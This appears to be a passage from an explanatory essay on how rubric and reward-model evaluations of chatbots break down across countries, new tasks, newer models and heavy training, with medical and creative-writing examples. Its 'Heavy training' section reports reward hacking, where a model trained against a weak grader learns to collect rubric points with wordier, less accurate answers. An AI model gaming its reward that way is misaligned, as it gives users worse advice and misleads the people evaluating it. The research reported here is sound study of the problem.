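Medical criteria often depend on where the doctor works. The first-choice drug in one country may be unavailable in another, emergency numbers differ, and referring a patient to a specialist assumes there is one nearby. A reward model trained on the judgements of one country's doctors can give a low score to good advice from another, and the score won't show that the difference is due to local practice.

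*ClinConsensus* shows how much local material a rubric can contain. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba had 141 physicians in China construct 2,500 cases across 36 specialties. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. The physicians drew on guidelines and local practice, and some criteria concern compliance with local regulations. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, and many of these name particular drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds.

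Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals then answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored the answers against the 30 criteria. On average, an answer met 10.19 criteria, and half of the answers met between 6 and 14.

The doctors may have given good advice and still scored low, because people write briefly and few would cover 30 points unprompted. Most of the physicians in the answering and scoring groups (80 of 135) were residents, who are still in specialist training. The team had also removed cases on which AI systems did well, leaving harder ones. Still, the AI systems in the main test met about 12 to 16 criteria per case, more than the doctors did, even though they were graded by GPT-5.1, which Zheng and colleagues consider strict. Criteria like these seem to measure how much an answer covers, and a model trained on them would probably write longer answers than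 a Chinese doctor would.

All of these physicians worked in China, so a change of country can't explain the low score. If anything, the score shows that criteria can fit badly even within one health system. To test the effect of location, researchers would give the same answers and criteria to doctors in a second country, and ask them to mark each criterion and say whether it applies where they work.

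Some criteria need only a change of wording for use in another country. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-written rubric for a suspected peanut allergy that tells the user to call emergency services "such as 911 or their local emergency number". Criteria about doses, drug names and referral routes need a local expert. A developer could keep the general criteria, have doctors in each country replace the local ones, and then check the new rubric on answers those doctors have ranked.

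Vote pools have geographical limits too, since most of Arena's early conversations were in English. Users elsewhere can vote against advice that doesn't work for them, but their votes may be too few to change the fitted scores.

### New tasks

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results. HealthBench's physicians had not written the criteria for this kind of text. In September 2026, the researchers sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded the Overviews, which earned 38.2% of the available points. The summaries scored 54.2% on accuracy but only 21.6% on completeness.

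The accuracy criteria should carry over fairly well, since a wrong dose is wrong in both a chat and a search result. Where physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained one. The completeness score is harder to interpret because HealthBench's physicians were judging replies in a conversation, while an Overview appears above a list of links that the reader can open. But the Overviews averaged 283 words, which is enough room to mention a warning sign or two, so part of the low score is probably due to real omissions.

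The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, was also used on a new kind of text, since the evidence that it agrees with physicians comes from HealthBench's own answers and not from search results. The remedy is to have physicians grade a sample of Overviews and identify which criteria make no sense for a search summary.

Reward models can also fail when a new task removes the cues they rely on. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The team screened out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, so that preferences depended on creativity, style or emotional effect. Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time. The paper contrasts this with the 95% accuracy that reward models reach on a test full of factual errors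 and unsafe answers.

The labels came from 11 annotators with experience of judging creative work. Four judged English texts and seven judged Chinese. They passed a test, trained for eight hours and scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The English labels therefore reflect the taste of four people trained on the same scale, and the reward models' errors may be due to that particular taste as well as to the difficulty of the task.

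The 52.7% also hides large differences between models. One model scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far too high to be luck, although the paper describes the group as no better than chance. Another was built by Nvidia for mathematics and would not be expected to judge poetry well. Its English results match those of a different model in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The large swings between genres are even weaker evidence. Scores on Chinese poetry range from 18.2% to 90%, but nearly all are multiples of one-eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs.

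However, reward models can transfer to creative writing. Three that write out their reasoning before choosing averaged about 65% accuracy across English and Chinese, and the best reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Gains in instruction following also seem to carry over, since Surge AI's model, trained on expert rubrics for single requests, improved in longer conversations.

Vote-trained models can fail on new tasks for the same reasons. Arena's voters may reward length and tidy formatting because these often accompany a good explanation, but bullet points rarely improve a short story. With either kind of model, a developer should collect a few hundred judgements on the new task before relying on the old scores.

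### Newer models

A reward model learns from the mistakes in its training answers, and better chatbots make different mistakes. Singh and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. They divided chatbots into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same chatbot.

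Every judge trained on the weak chatbots' answers did worse on the strong chatbots' answers. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, because a strong chatbot gets the easy ones right every time and leaves no wrong answer to compare. Comparing old and new judges on the same test gives cleaner evidence. Judges trained on strong answers scored up to 7.6 points higher than the old judges on the strong chatbots' answers, and about the same on the weak chatbots' answers. The labels came from an answer key, so the study doesn't show whether experts' preferences go out of date as quickly as their examples of errors do.

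Rubrics have a simpler version of the problem. A criterion separates two answers only if one passes and the other fails. If a share p of all answers pass, the chance that two randomly chosen answers get different marks is:

2p(1 − p)

A pass/fail criterion separates two answers only when one passes and the other fails. If half of all answers pass, this happens in 50% of randomly drawn pairs. If 95% pass, it happens in 9.5%, and if every answer passes, the criterion adds the same points to all of them. When an expert writes criteria around the faults of this year's chatbot, next year's may pass nearly all of them.

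Tkachenko and colleagues call the room left for better answers "headroom". Their program has a language model write an answer that satisfies every criterion in a rubric. In a second call, a model without the rubric lists what the answer still lacks, and the program turns the relevant gaps into new criteria. The team built rubrics with answers from GPT-5.1 and a much weaker model, then used these rubrics to rank answers from eight other models, some of them newer. On HealthBench, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.39 with those from the physicians' rubrics, which was better than the other machine-written rubrics in the study but far from a close match. The team acknowledges not knowing whether the rubrics will still work on stronger models.

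The *Rubricon* training experiment was more successful. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on *Rubricon* criteria for 1,204 HealthBench questions raised its score under the physicians' criteria by 20.5% on 500 other questions. The program that wrote the training criteria had seen an expert-written answer to each question, so the result supports the earlier finding that machines write useful criteria when they have such an answer. It also shows that the model did not merely learn the wording of one rubric.

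The three psychiatrists' disagreements also varied with the chatbot, so both the experts and the reward model need to be checked again for each new chatbot. Developers can have experts judge a small batch of answers after each major update and add those judgements to the training data. Reward models trained on votes also become outdated as chatbots change, but a popular site collects votes on new chatbots as soon as they appear, while an expert panel has to be paid to return.

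### Heavy training

Heavy training can lead to over-optimisation, where the training score keeps rising while actual quality falls. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. This doesn't fit the pattern of over-optimisation, because the training score itself fell.

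Rao and Callison-Burch chose the version that scored best on 81 other prompts. It scored 0.795, compared with 0.756 before training, but using the same prompts to choose and evaluate a version favours one that scored well by luck. When they generated new answers and used a different grader, the gain was only 0.023 and could have been due to chance.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of over-optimisation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong automatic grader to apply the rubrics. Every 25 steps, three leading AI models re-marked the criteria that the training grader had newly counted as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one.

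The weak grader often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied. For example, if a criterion required a drug's dose and its main side effect, an answer that gave only the dose might earn the points. The strong grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

The team also tested the medical models on HealthBench, using criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training score was still rising. The other model kept improving to the end.

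Part of the problem remained even with a better grader. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading AI models to compare the final medical model from the strong-grader run with the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. HealthBench scores did not show this decline, probably because HealthBench also uses a rubric that mostly rewards what an answer includes.

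About 90% of the points in the training rubrics were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something was absent. Physicians' criteria in HealthBench were more balanced, at 76% and 22.5%. The training rubrics were machine-written and AI models did all the judging, so the experiment doesn't show how far physicians' ratings would fall for a model trained on physicians' rubrics. It does suggest that experts should spend more of their time on what an answer must not do.

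This conflicts with some advice on making rubrics better at separating good answers from weak ones. *Rubricon* deletes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, and in the peanut allergy case it removed several prohibitions, including one against saying that the friend could safely be treated at home. A prohibition that every current answer obeys doesn't help rank those answers, but during training it may be the only thing that stops the chatbot from learning to do what it forbids. A developer may therefore need a shorter rubric for comparing chatbots and a longer one for training them.

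Several remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on the same list twice. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues instead propose a way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three outside graders' scores peaked. But the gap can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

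Vote-trained reward models are just as exposed. *RubricArmor* cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a more trusted one. For either kind of model, the most direct check is to have people who haven't seen the rubric compare new answers with old ones at several points during training. At the $10 per judgement that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers, 100 comparisons at each of five points would cost $5,000.
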